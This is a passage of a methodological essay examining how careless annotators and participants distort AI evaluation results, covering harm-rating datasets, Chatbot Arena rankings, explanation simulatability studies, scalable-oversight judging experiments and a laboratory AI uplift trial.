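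Li and colleagues inserted three attention checks, each an instruction to give a rating in a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of them. With ranges that wide, someone who clicked at random throughout would pass all three about 1% of the time. But someone who clicked at random on one prompt in five would pass all three about 60% of the time, and the task typically took 65 minutes, long enough for many people's attention to wander.

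Each participant saw the prompts in a random order, so wandering attention should have affected the three equivalent pairs about equally. But the two ratings in a pair differed by more than 30 points for 24% of people on the reactor pair, 22% on a pair about finding security flaws in software, and only 5% on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Two random ratings between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points about half the time, and a random rating and a sensible low one do so more often, so at most about 10% of people can have answered the Goldman Sachs pair at random. The same amount of carelessness would explain only about 5 of the 22 to 24 percentage points on the other two pairs.

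I think Ghafouri and colleagues are right that inattention explains only a small part of the changes in this dataset, unless people skimmed the technical prompts much more than the easy ones. Wording explains some of the rest, since the first reactor prompt averaged 80 and the second 65. The two software prompts averaged 48 and 49, so the changes there went in both directions and look more like people deciding afresh each time.

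### Does the inconsistency measure favour harsh raters?

The most striking claim is that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

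inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings).

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than people above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

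Because the ratio is divided by each person's own spread, nobody gets a low one just by rating everything between 90 and 100. But the measure favours people who rate every prompt on a dangerous subject near the top. Given five prompts about weapons and five about taxes, each set ranging from innocent to harmful, it would favour someone who rated all five weapons prompts near the top.

| | Weapons prompts | Tax prompts | Average rating | Ratio for weapons |
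|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Blunt rater | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60 | 0 |

The careful rater, who distinguishes a question about gun laws from a request for help with smuggling, gets the same ratio as someone clicking at random, while the blunt rater, who reacts only to the subject, gets a perfect ratio and rates prompts 20 points higher on average. PluriHarms has many such gradations, because Li and colleagues wrote versions of each request at 11 levels of harm and mostly selected ones from the middle of the range. Some, perhaps most, of the 13-point gap could therefore come from counting blunt raters as consistent. Comparing only prompts at the same level of harm would help to settle this.

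Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, removing these annotators flipped the verdict on only 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the consistent annotators instead flipped it on 11. Only the sum of the two counts comes to about 18.6% of the prompts.

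Some flips would happen whoever was removed, because so many of the prompts are borderline. If 53 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, discarding half of them at random would leave a majority saying it is not harmful about one time in five. The 17 flips need to be compared with the number that random removal would cause. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

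### Leaderboards built on votes

On a voting leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into ratings, on a scale where

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

A model that wins 65% of its contests against another is 108 Elo points ahead. If 20% of votes are random, its measured win rate falls to 62% and its measured lead to 85 points. The ranking stays the same, but readers will underestimate the difference between the models.

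Rankings are more fragile when models are close. A model with a 5-point lead wins 50.7% of the time. Detecting that lead with 80% power from direct contests alone takes about 38,000 attentive votes, or 59,000 if 20% of votes are random. Contests against other models also provide some evidence, but neighbouring positions on a leaderboard are often weak evidence of which model is better.

Random votes can reverse a ranking when models face different opponents. Suppose model A plays only a weak model and beats it 95% of the time. Model B beats a middling model 80% of the time, and the middling model beats the weak one 80% of the time. A is then rated 512 points above the weak model and B 482 points above it. If 20% of votes are random, the measured win rates fall to 86% and 74%, which puts A 315 points above the weak model and B 363, so B overtakes A. Collecting more votes does not correct this,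 because random votes shrink one large gap more than two moderate ones. The problem disappears if every pair of models meets equally often, and matching models of similar strength reduces it.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced 10% with random votes, and tracked the rankings of three models. One stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th, and one fell from 36th to 41st. Because the models moved in different directions, the changes look like reshuffling among models with similar ratings, and all three appeared in few contests. When the researchers instead gave 10% of votes to the model they were tracking, all three rose. They could not say how many real voters click at random because nobody had studied it.

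In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

| Contests | Judge | Removals needed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
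| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two votes in the first row, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. It doesn't show that two random clicks would change the leader, because Huang and colleagues picked the most damaging votes they could find. Rankings can be this sensitive even without careless voters, since removing 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games changed the top team. The researchers suggest that MT-bench rankings are sturdier because the benchmark uses experts and carefully written questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the rankings were also fairly sturdy with a language model as judge. MT-bench also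 has only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

Still, random clicking produces votes like those two. If attentive voters pick the stronger model 95% of the time and 20% of all votes are random, upsets rise from 5% to 14% of contests, and about 70% of them come from random votes. An upset affects Bradley–Terry scores more than an expected result does, so checking the voters behind the biggest upsets is an easy way to look for careless voting.

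Voters can also manipulate rankings deliberately. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley–Terry rankings are still highly vulnerable to this.

### Filtering noise without filtering values

Removing the annotators who disagree most with the majority can remove attentive annotators with a minority taste before random clickers. In the earlier example, most annotators chose the detailed reply 80% of the time and a minority chose it 20% of the time. The minority therefore agrees with the majority's choice in 20% of comparisons, while a random clicker agrees in 50%, so the filter will discard the whole minority first.

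Repeating comparisons does not favor either taste. If each choice were independent, both groups would repeat their own choice 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random clickers. But this difference is small, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of items, which is 10 repeats for someone who labels 200 comparisons. An annotator with a real preference would match on about 7 of them and a random clicker on about 5, so either could easily look like the other by chance.

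Li and colleagues offer evidence that much disagreement between raters is worth keeping. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual participants' harm ratings. Its average error was 19 points when it saw examples of the same person's ratings and 25 points when it saw the group's. Random ratings would not have improved its predictions, so people's departures from the average must be partly stable. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person rates everything high or low, which is a habit of using the scale and doesn't necessarily reflect their values.

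Filtering by the inconsistency ratio would mostly remove permissive people, because the ratio correlates strongly with average harm ratings. It probably wouldn't remove one demographic group wholesale, since demographic traits hardly predicted the ratio. A developer who used this filter could end up with a model that refuses more requests and believe that they had only cleaned the data.

Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters by how they rank models overall, because people who disagree about single replies tend to agree more about which models are better. This is less harsh on voters with unusual opinions than counting disagreements, though a minority who consistently prefer a different style could still look suspicious. They also suggest asking voters for written reasons, but this is a weaker test of effort now that a chatbot can write them.

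It is safer to exclude people for failing checks that don't depend on taste. A person who ignores a plain instruction, chooses between two long replies in three seconds or prefers gibberish to a correct answer is probably not expressing a minority value. I would keep dissenters who pass these checks and model their preferences separately. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving out greetings and other exchanges that nobody has views about, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

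### Which conclusions are exposed

How far a preference can be trusted depends on its size and on what careless people do instead of judging.

| Attentive people who prefer a reply | Measured share with 20% random clicks | Share of people always picking the other reply that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 9% |
| 60% | 58% | 17% |
| 65% | 62% | 23% |
| 80% | 74% | 38% |
| 95% | 86% | 47% |

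Careless answers are unlikely to reverse the direction of a large preference, particularly when many people have compared the two replies directly. If annotators choose refusals to help with bomb-making 86% of the time, no plausible amount of carelessness could be hiding the opposite preference. Random votes are also unlikely to reverse a 100-point lead on a leaderboard if the two models have often been compared with each other or with the same opponents, though organised manipulation might.

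Random clicks make the size of a preference less certain. A measured win rate of 62% could be a true rate of 65% with 20% random clicks, or 67% with 30%, and a developer can't tell which from agreement between annotators. This matters whenever someone uses score gaps to trade one aim against another, or treats a reward model's 70% confidence as the share of people who would agree.

Careless annotators most easily distort small preferences for features that can be seen without reading, such as length. If longer replies win 55% of comparisons, 10% of annotators choosing by length could have produced the whole effect, even if everyone else was indifferent. A developer can test this by comparing replies of equal length, or by checking whether the preference persists among annotators who spent long enough on the page to read both. Neighbouring places on a leaderboard, preferences on rare subjects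 and majority verdicts on borderline prompts are also vulnerable, because the margin is so thin, or the labels so few, that the result could change even if every annotator paid attention.

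## Studies of whether explanations help people predict or check a model

In forward simulation, the standard simulatability study, people look at some cases along with the model's outputs, and one group also sees explanations. Everyone then predicts the model's output on new cases. Hong and Roth's follow-up questions are a variant called counterfactual simulation.

Researchers also have to decide whether to show explanations during the test. An explanation shown during the test may give the answer away. If explanations appear only during training, people have to remember what they learned from a few examples, and a real benefit may fade before the test.

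### Skipped explanations and longer tasks

Accuracy in these studies is often close to guessing, and explanations raise it by a few percentage points at most. Detecting a rise from 55% to 58% with 80% power takes about 4,300 answers per group, or about 6,700 if 20% of answers are random. Hong and Roth had 700 answers with explanations and 700 without.

Explanations also give people something extra to skip. A participant can read every question, think about it and answer sensibly without looking at the explanation. This person isn't a random respondent and will pass most attention checks, but they do no better with the explanation than without it. If *s* is the share of non-random participants who skip the explanation, then

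measured gain = (1 − ε)(1 − *s*) × gain among people who read it.

Suppose an explanation raises its readers' accuracy from 60% to 70%, but 15% of participants answer at random and 40% of the others skip the explanation. The measured gain is then 0.85 × 0.6 × 10, or about 5 points. This understates by half how much the explanation helps someone who reads it, but it is a fair estimate of what adding the explanation to a product would achieve if the product's users skipped it just as often.

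The extra reading that explanations require can also make the explanation group more careless than the comparison group, which can hide a real gain or make it look like a loss. Giving the comparison group a neutral text of similar length would make the two tasks equally tiring. Recording how long each explanation stays on the screen would help identify people who skipped it.

### How many participants these studies exclude

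Some exclusion rates are very high. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 367 (41%). Participants used written rules to work out which foods or medicines a computer would recommend to an alien, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. Almost everyone excluded had failed twice to get all three practice questions right. The researchers wanted to remove people who were rushing for the money, and acknowledged that the exclusions might also raise accuracy artificially.

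More complicated rules slowed people down. Newly defined concepts increased response times by up to about 20 seconds per question but had no clear effect on accuracy. This may be partly because the practice questions had already screened out people who struggled with such rules. Each remaining participant saw both simple and complicated rules, so the exclusions didn't make participants in one condition more able than those in another. But the result applies only to people who can follow the rules.

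*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) checked attention throughout the task instead. Its 160 participants from Mechanical Turk rated a search assistant's answers, some of which came with sources, a confidence level and a warning about limitations. After each of ten answers, participants chose the best of three summaries, and the researchers rejected anyone who chose wrongly more than three times. Someone choosing at random would pass about 2% of the time.

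The summaries tested whether people had read the answer, so someone who ignored the explanation could still pass. Łajewska and colleagues found that participants noticed when the stated confidence didn't match their own, but did not detect irrelevant warnings about limitations. The warnings may have been hard to judge, or many people may never have read them. They also found no clear difference between written and visual explanations, but they split 160 people across ten versions of the task, so each version had only about 16 participants.

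The most informative recent study, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), excluded 165 of 500 Prolific participants (33%) for failing comprehension questions, and cites similar studies that excluded 24% and 29%. Prolific usually has few careless participants, so many of those excluded had probably misunderstood the charts. The screening may also have biased the results in favour of explanations. Some questions required people to read an explanation chart, which the group without explanations did not need to understand. If that group answered only the basic questions, the explanation groups passed a harder test and may have been more able on average.

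### Random or confused

Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to predict how a model would classify a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income from five features, such as the wine's acidity and alcohol content. One group saw no explanations. Another saw bars showing how important each feature was. A third saw attribution bars, which also show the direction in which each feature pushed the model's prediction. After ten training cases with feedback, participants in the two explanation groups predicted 18 cases with the bars and 18 without, and then everyone did a second session. Participants earned £9 for about 35 minutes.

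| Accuracy when the bars were available | No explanation | Importance bars | Attribution bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Forest | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| Wine | 61% | 65% | 84% |

The researchers had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the task, and turned the students' strategies into mathematical models. One strategy, for instance, was to add up the bars, and another was to recall earlier cases with similar values on the most important features. For each participant, the researchers identified the model that best fitted each set of 18 answers. A coin-toss model fitted best for 14.2% of participants.

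If 14.2% of participants in every group answer at random, a true gain of 10 points will appear as about 8.6, and a study will need 1.36 times as many people to detect it. Participants who ignore the explanations may reduce the measured gain more. Among participants who used a recognisable strategy, 22% to 35% seemed to rely on a few fixed features and ignore the importance bars on the screen. If 14.2% of participants guess and 30% of the rest ignore the bars, a 10-point gain among people who use the bars will appear as 6 points.

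Someone whose answers are best explained as random was not necessarily careless. The researchers compared strategies by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each strategy for its three adjustable settings but doesn't penalise a coin toss, which has none. With only 18 answers, a strategy has to match about 15 of them to beat the coin toss, assuming it predicts each answer with equal confidence. Someone who follows a strategy but departs from it four times will look random. The published scores also don't quite fit the stated method. A coin toss always scores about 25.0 on 18 two-way choices, so nobody's best score should be higher (lower is better), yet the averages are between 25.7 and 26.0. The 14.2% is best treated as a rough figure.

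Other evidence suggests confusion. Everyone had passed the comprehension questions. The random share was 14.3% in the first session and 14.0% in the second, whereas boredom would normally make it rise. On the forest task with attribution bars, average accuracy was 95%, so at most about 11% of that group can have been guessing. That limit is slightly below 14.2%, which would make sense if some people guess only when the task confuses them. But the group had only about 30 people, so chance could easily explain the difference. One of the students who thought aloud had tried to use the importance bars but gave up because the resulting predictions were sometimes wrong.

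When researchers decide whom to exclude, it matters why people guessed, because the explanation itself may have confused them. Suppose people score 65% without an explanation. With it, 85% of them score 75%, while the other 15% become so confused that they guess and score 50%. The average with the explanation is about 71%, a gain of 6 points. A researcher who removes the guessers as careless will report a gain of 10 points and hide the explanation's main fault. Response times and a few very easy cases would help to distinguish careless participants from confused ones.

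### Could carelessness explain the null results?

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. After each guess, participants edited the review to make the model less sure of its label. During training, the explanation groups saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model. The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, were Mechanical Turk workers who had done well on a short trial task. Each spent 90 minutes on 30 reviews and earned $20 plus bonuses.

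Without explanations, people correctly predicted the outputs of a simple word-counting model 53% of the time and those of BERT, an older language model, 57% of the time. None of the explanations clearly improved their accuracy. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies of text and image models also found that explanations did not reliably help people predict outputs.

The table shows what share of participants would have to answer at random to reduce a true gain of 10 points to the measured gain. The last column uses the top of the 95% confidence interval instead, in case sampling error also made the measured gain too small.

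| Explanation | Measured gain in points | Random share needed | Share needed at top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights, simple model | 2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | 77% | 33% |
| LIME highlights, BERT | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | No share below 100% | 46% |
| Word weights from a simpler imitation of BERT | 3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | 66% | 12% |
| Language model's own explanations (Hong and Roth) | 2.0 (about −3 to 7) | 80% | 30% |

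The interval for Hong and Roth is a rough calculation that treats all 700 answers in each condition as independent. LIME estimates which words mattered by fitting a simple model to the predictions around one example.

Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for any of these results, because at least two thirds of participants would have to be guessing. Carelessness and bad luck together could hide a 10-point gain from the imitation's word weights, since it is quite plausible for 12% of participants on Mechanical Turk to answer at random. These studies are too small to rule out moderate benefits, even if no one was careless.

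The editing task gives better evidence about attention. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review. With LIME, 49% of the words they replaced were among the 20% most strongly highlighted, so they were evidently looking at the highlights. Following the highlights did not help them, however. They changed the model's label on only 8% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no highlights, a difference small enough to be chance.

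Another group saw the imitation's word weights and a list of 40 words that BERT associated with genuine or fake reviews. In the test, which they took without the explanations, they changed BERT's label on 32% of reviews. They had paid enough attention to learn something about the model and use it later, but they predicted its labels correctly only 56% of the time. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn that particular words matter without knowing how all the words in a review combine, which fits the results much better than carelessness does.

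In Hong and Roth's study, the easiest questions were those where the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some". Participants with explanations got 84% of these right, so at most 32% of their answers to them were random. If the same limit applied to the other questions, the measured gain of 2 points could represent a true gain of at most about 3. The true gain could be 10 points only if guessing were at its maximum and the measured gain had also fallen as low as chance allows.

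The participants were student volunteers, and most were interested in AI research. They had to give a written reason for every prediction, and say so if they were guessing. Many quoted the explanation in their reasons. One person predicted that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school, because the explanation mentioned a programme for eligible students only. Another had read the explanation but could not tell what the model would do, because the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed.

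Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results are also evidence against blaming poor results in general on careless participants. On the forest task, importance bars were associated with a gain of 4 points and attribution bars with a gain of 37, although the participants came from the same pool and earned the same pay. People used the bars when they made the answer easy to work out. However, attribution bars nearly reveal the answer, and people who had trained with them scored only 57% once the bars were removed, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation.

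### Judging a model's answers

In a related kind of experiment, people judge whether a model's answer is correct, sometimes with the help of arguments or critiques. AI safety researchers call this scalable oversight when it aims to let people supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. A careless judge may simply accept the model's answer, so carelessness doesn't necessarily move accuracy towards chance.

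In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people from Prolific four difficult two-choice questions each, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with a version of GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both options. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

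The researchers replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or made more than three mistakes on questions about the instructions. The remaining participants typically spent 7 minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model.

| Judge | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
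|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Actual participants | About 82% | About 38% | 71% |

If participants had only copied or clicked at random, the first two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to about 120, so some participants must have been able to tell when the model was wrong. This was partly because the model sometimes switched to supporting the right answer, as it did in 20 of the 72 cases where a participant overcame its original mistake. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer from several of them.

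The conversations also give a rough idea of how many people were guessing. The participant had learned nothing useful from the model in only six of the 72 cases. If all six were lucky guesses, about six other people probably guessed wrong, which makes 12 of 192, or 6%. Guessing on that scale would lower the group's score by only a point or two.

People who read arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about −2 to 10 points, so the study can't rule out a useful overall benefit, even if everyone was attentive. In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. Respondents who carelessly copied the model's answer would have weakened that effect, because they get every such question wrong with or without arguments.

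The researchers listed uneven commitment among Prolific participants as a limitation, and designed a second study to reduce it. They hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, all of whom had completed a smaller version of the task conscientiously. Each was paid at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then searched the web for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

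The list did not help. People who had it averaged 73%, and the others averaged 74%. The confidence interval for the difference is roughly −3 to 1 points, and the study was designed to detect an improvement of about 8. Careless participants could shrink an 8-point improvement to 1 point, the top of the interval, only if they made up 88% of the sample, which is hard to believe of people who recorded themselves doing the work. Poor advice is a better explanation, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would guide a non-expert's research productively.

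There is some sign that the two groups differed in effort, though. In the first wave of 67 people, who received a fixed payment for each question, the group with the list did 2 points worse than the other group. In the second wave, which added a $15 bonus for most correct answers, it did 1 point better. Perhaps reading the list took time away from useful research until there was a bonus for accuracy. But the instructions also changed between the waves, and the second had only 39 people, so another study would need to test this.

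Most freelancers seem to have followed GPT-4. In the group without the list, scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points. If people had answered independently, with a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. Ten other freelancers who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12, and two scored higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main study. Among those 106, web research increased confidence in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The screen recordings are valuable because the answers would look much the same if people had copied GPT-4 out of boredom.

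Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues that had a more encouraging result, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got it wrong sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On a reading-comprehension task, the number of messages made no clear difference.

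The reanalysis suggests that people answered factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy would be more accurate than either people or the model alone, even if nobody could detect the model's mistakes, but its advantage would shrink as models learned more of what people know. The message counts don't prove that people used it, since people also ask more about questions they find hard. Excluding the people who sent the fewest messages would have removed many correct answers, so a short conversation is an unreliable sign of carelessness.

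Researchers can prevent copying the model's answers from looking like good judgement by making the model right on exactly half of the questions. Copying then scores 50%, the same as random clicking. Several experiments on AI debate have done this, but it makes the model unrealistically unreliable, and participants may learn to distrust it. Otherwise, researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong model answers, because a judge who never notices a mistake can still have a high overall score.

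### Using a model as the predictor

A language model can replace the human participant and predict another model's outputs with and without explanations. This removes the risk that participants skip the explanations out of boredom or to finish sooner. The 2023 benchmark *ALMANACS* used this method and found that, averaged across all topics, none of the explanation methods it tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

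Hong and Roth gave their task to people and two language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points on average for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 2 points for people. This suggests that the explanations contained plenty of information that people failed to use.

But much of the difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 made a prediction on 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions where it made a prediction rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

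The predictions of the language model that substituted for people also matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time on the questions that both answered, with or without explanations. A method that helps the language model may therefore do little for a person. The language model may also depend less on explanations if its training included facts that people don't know, or if it shares tendencies with the model it is predicting.

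Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried a more human-like substitute, simulating participants with strategies fitted to real ones. The simulated participants' average accuracy across conditions closely followed the human averages, but the simulation estimated the benefit of explanations less reliably. On the wine task, attribution bars raised accuracy by 23 points for people and 16 for simulated participants. Simulated participants can misread explanations only in ways the researchers have already observed and programmed, so the researchers recommend using them to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in studies with real users.

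Model judges have sometimes reproduced a human result. Recchia and colleagues compare their first study with one by Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges. In both studies, arguments for each side helped when the model being judged was wrong. When that model was right, the arguments made the language-model judges less accurate but not the human judges. Someone choosing a method based on the model judges would have expected a loss of accuracy that didn't occur with people.

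Using a model as the predictor is most useful before a human study. If an explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, it may contain little that would help anyone, and recruiting more attentive participants is unlikely to change the result. If the explanation helps the model a lot but doesn't help people much, researchers can check whether people opened it, how long they spent on it, and whether a clearer version helps.

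## Uplift trials

When the outcome of a trial is a completed task, such as growing human cells in a laboratory, participants can't succeed by clicking at random. Instead, careless participants may not try, stop attending, ignore the AI on offer or, in the comparison group, use AI against the rules. How much this distorts the result depends partly on whether researchers report the difference between the two groups' success rates or the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

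### What low effort does to the numbers

Suppose that 40% of people would succeed with AI and 20% without it if everyone took part as intended.

| What happens | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part as intended | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 25% of both groups never try | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | 15 points |
| 20% of both groups guess among four options | 37% | 21% | 1.8 | 16 points |
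| 30% of the AI group ignore the AI | 34% | 20% | 1.7 | 14 points |
| 20% of the comparison group secretly use AI | 40% | 24% | 1.7 | 16 points |
| Both of the last two | 34% | 24% | 1.4 | 10 points |

Let *p*₁ be the success rate with AI among people who try, and *p*₀ the rate without it. If a share *u* of each group never tries and nobody succeeds by luck, the measured rates are (1 − *u*)*p*₁ and (1 − *u*)*p*₀. Their ratio is still *p*₁/*p*₀, but their difference is multiplied by 1 − *u*. People who stop paying attention before they succeed have the same effect.

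Statistical power falls too. Detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 20% with 80% power takes about 80 people per group, while detecting one between 30% and 15% takes about 120. If the same share of people answered randomly instead of all failing, the trial would need slightly more participants, because guessing adds more noise.

Participants can succeed without trying by guessing. As with random answers to questions about rare events, lucky guesses add the same amount to both groups' success rates, which pulls the ratio of those rates towards 1.

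Using the wrong tools also pulls the ratio towards 1. If a share *k* of the AI group gets no benefit from AI, and a share *h* of the comparison group gets the full benefit, then

measured difference = (1 − *h* − *k*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

provided that these people are otherwise as able as the rest.

AI may also affect who tries. If a share *u*₁ of the AI group and *u*₀ of the comparison group never try,

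measured ratio = (*p*₁/*p*₀) × (1 − *u*₁)/(1 − *u*₀).

If AI doesn't improve anyone's skill, but 10% of people with it and 30% of people without it never start, the ratio of their success rates is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. That ratio reflects a real effect on hesitant people, because more of them succeed when a tool gets them started. But it overstates how much AI would help someone determined to build a weapon, who would start without it.

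Many participants make only a partial effort, and they may get less out of AI because they accept its first answer. Suppose half of each group makes a partial effort and succeeds 10% of the time with or without AI, while the other half succeeds 40% of the time with AI and 20% without. The average success rates are then 25% with AI and 15% without, a ratio of 1.7 instead of the 2 found among those who try fully. Low effort can therefore shrink the ratio even when it is equally common in both groups.

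### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before randomisation. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, but Hong and colleagues don't say that it depended on success.

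| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Cells, DNA and virus together (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

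The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the main outcome. Only nine finished across both groups, and they calculate that the trial therefore had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Low effort could help explain why only nine participants finished. If it was equally common in both groups, though, it doesn't explain the four-to-five split, because people who never try reduce the number of finishers without changing the odds of which group each one comes from. If AI doubled the chance of finishing, each finisher would have about a 67% chance of coming from the AI group, but that group would still supply four or fewer of the nine about 14% of the time. The trial may therefore have missed a doubling by chance, and more finishers would have made that less likely.

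Low effort is also not a good explanation for the shortage of finishers. About 65% of the internet-only group would have had to make no attempt for low effort alone to reduce its completion rate from 18.8% to 6.6%. Yet 78% of the group passed the liquid-measuring test, and 55% kept cells alive through three rounds of growth. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

Participants could still have lost motivation later. The largest shortfall was in assembling DNA, where the plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only group would succeed, but only 18% did. However, the chat logs suggest a different problem for the AI group. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

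Both groups also reported similar effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, each averaged 5.7 for effort in the first week. In the last week, the AI group averaged 5.1 and the internet-only group 5.4. These ratings are only moderately reassuring, because participants rated only the tasks they said they had worked on, so someone who avoided the DNA task would not have lowered its effort rating.

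### Who used AI, and who didn't

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) over the eight weeks. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without using the AI. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although a chatbot might have spotted a problem in a photo of their cells. That figure is probably too high, because the count excluded images sent to Claude, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens.

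Neither heavier AI use nor more images clearly predicted success at growing cells, so the trial doesn't show that participants would have done much better if they had used AI properly. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't exclude a substantial benefit. Participants who were stuck might also have used AI more, which would hide a benefit.

In the internet-only group, 4 of the 69 people who answered a question about AI use admitted using it, two of them only once. Seven others gave no data. Even if all 11 had used AI and received its full benefit, a true risk ratio of 2 would have fallen only to about 1.75. About 40% of the group would have had to get the full benefit to reduce a true ratio of 1.5 to the 1.25 measured for growing cells. The study's devices and network blocked AI tools, so secret use on that scale would have had to happen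 elsewhere.

### Why the per-protocol result is not a clean correction

An intention-to-treat analysis counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the study's rules, which here mainly meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and it excluded 25 people.

| Growing human cells | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | Difference | One-sided P |
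|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Followed the rules | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| Removed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | 0.92 | −1.3 points | |

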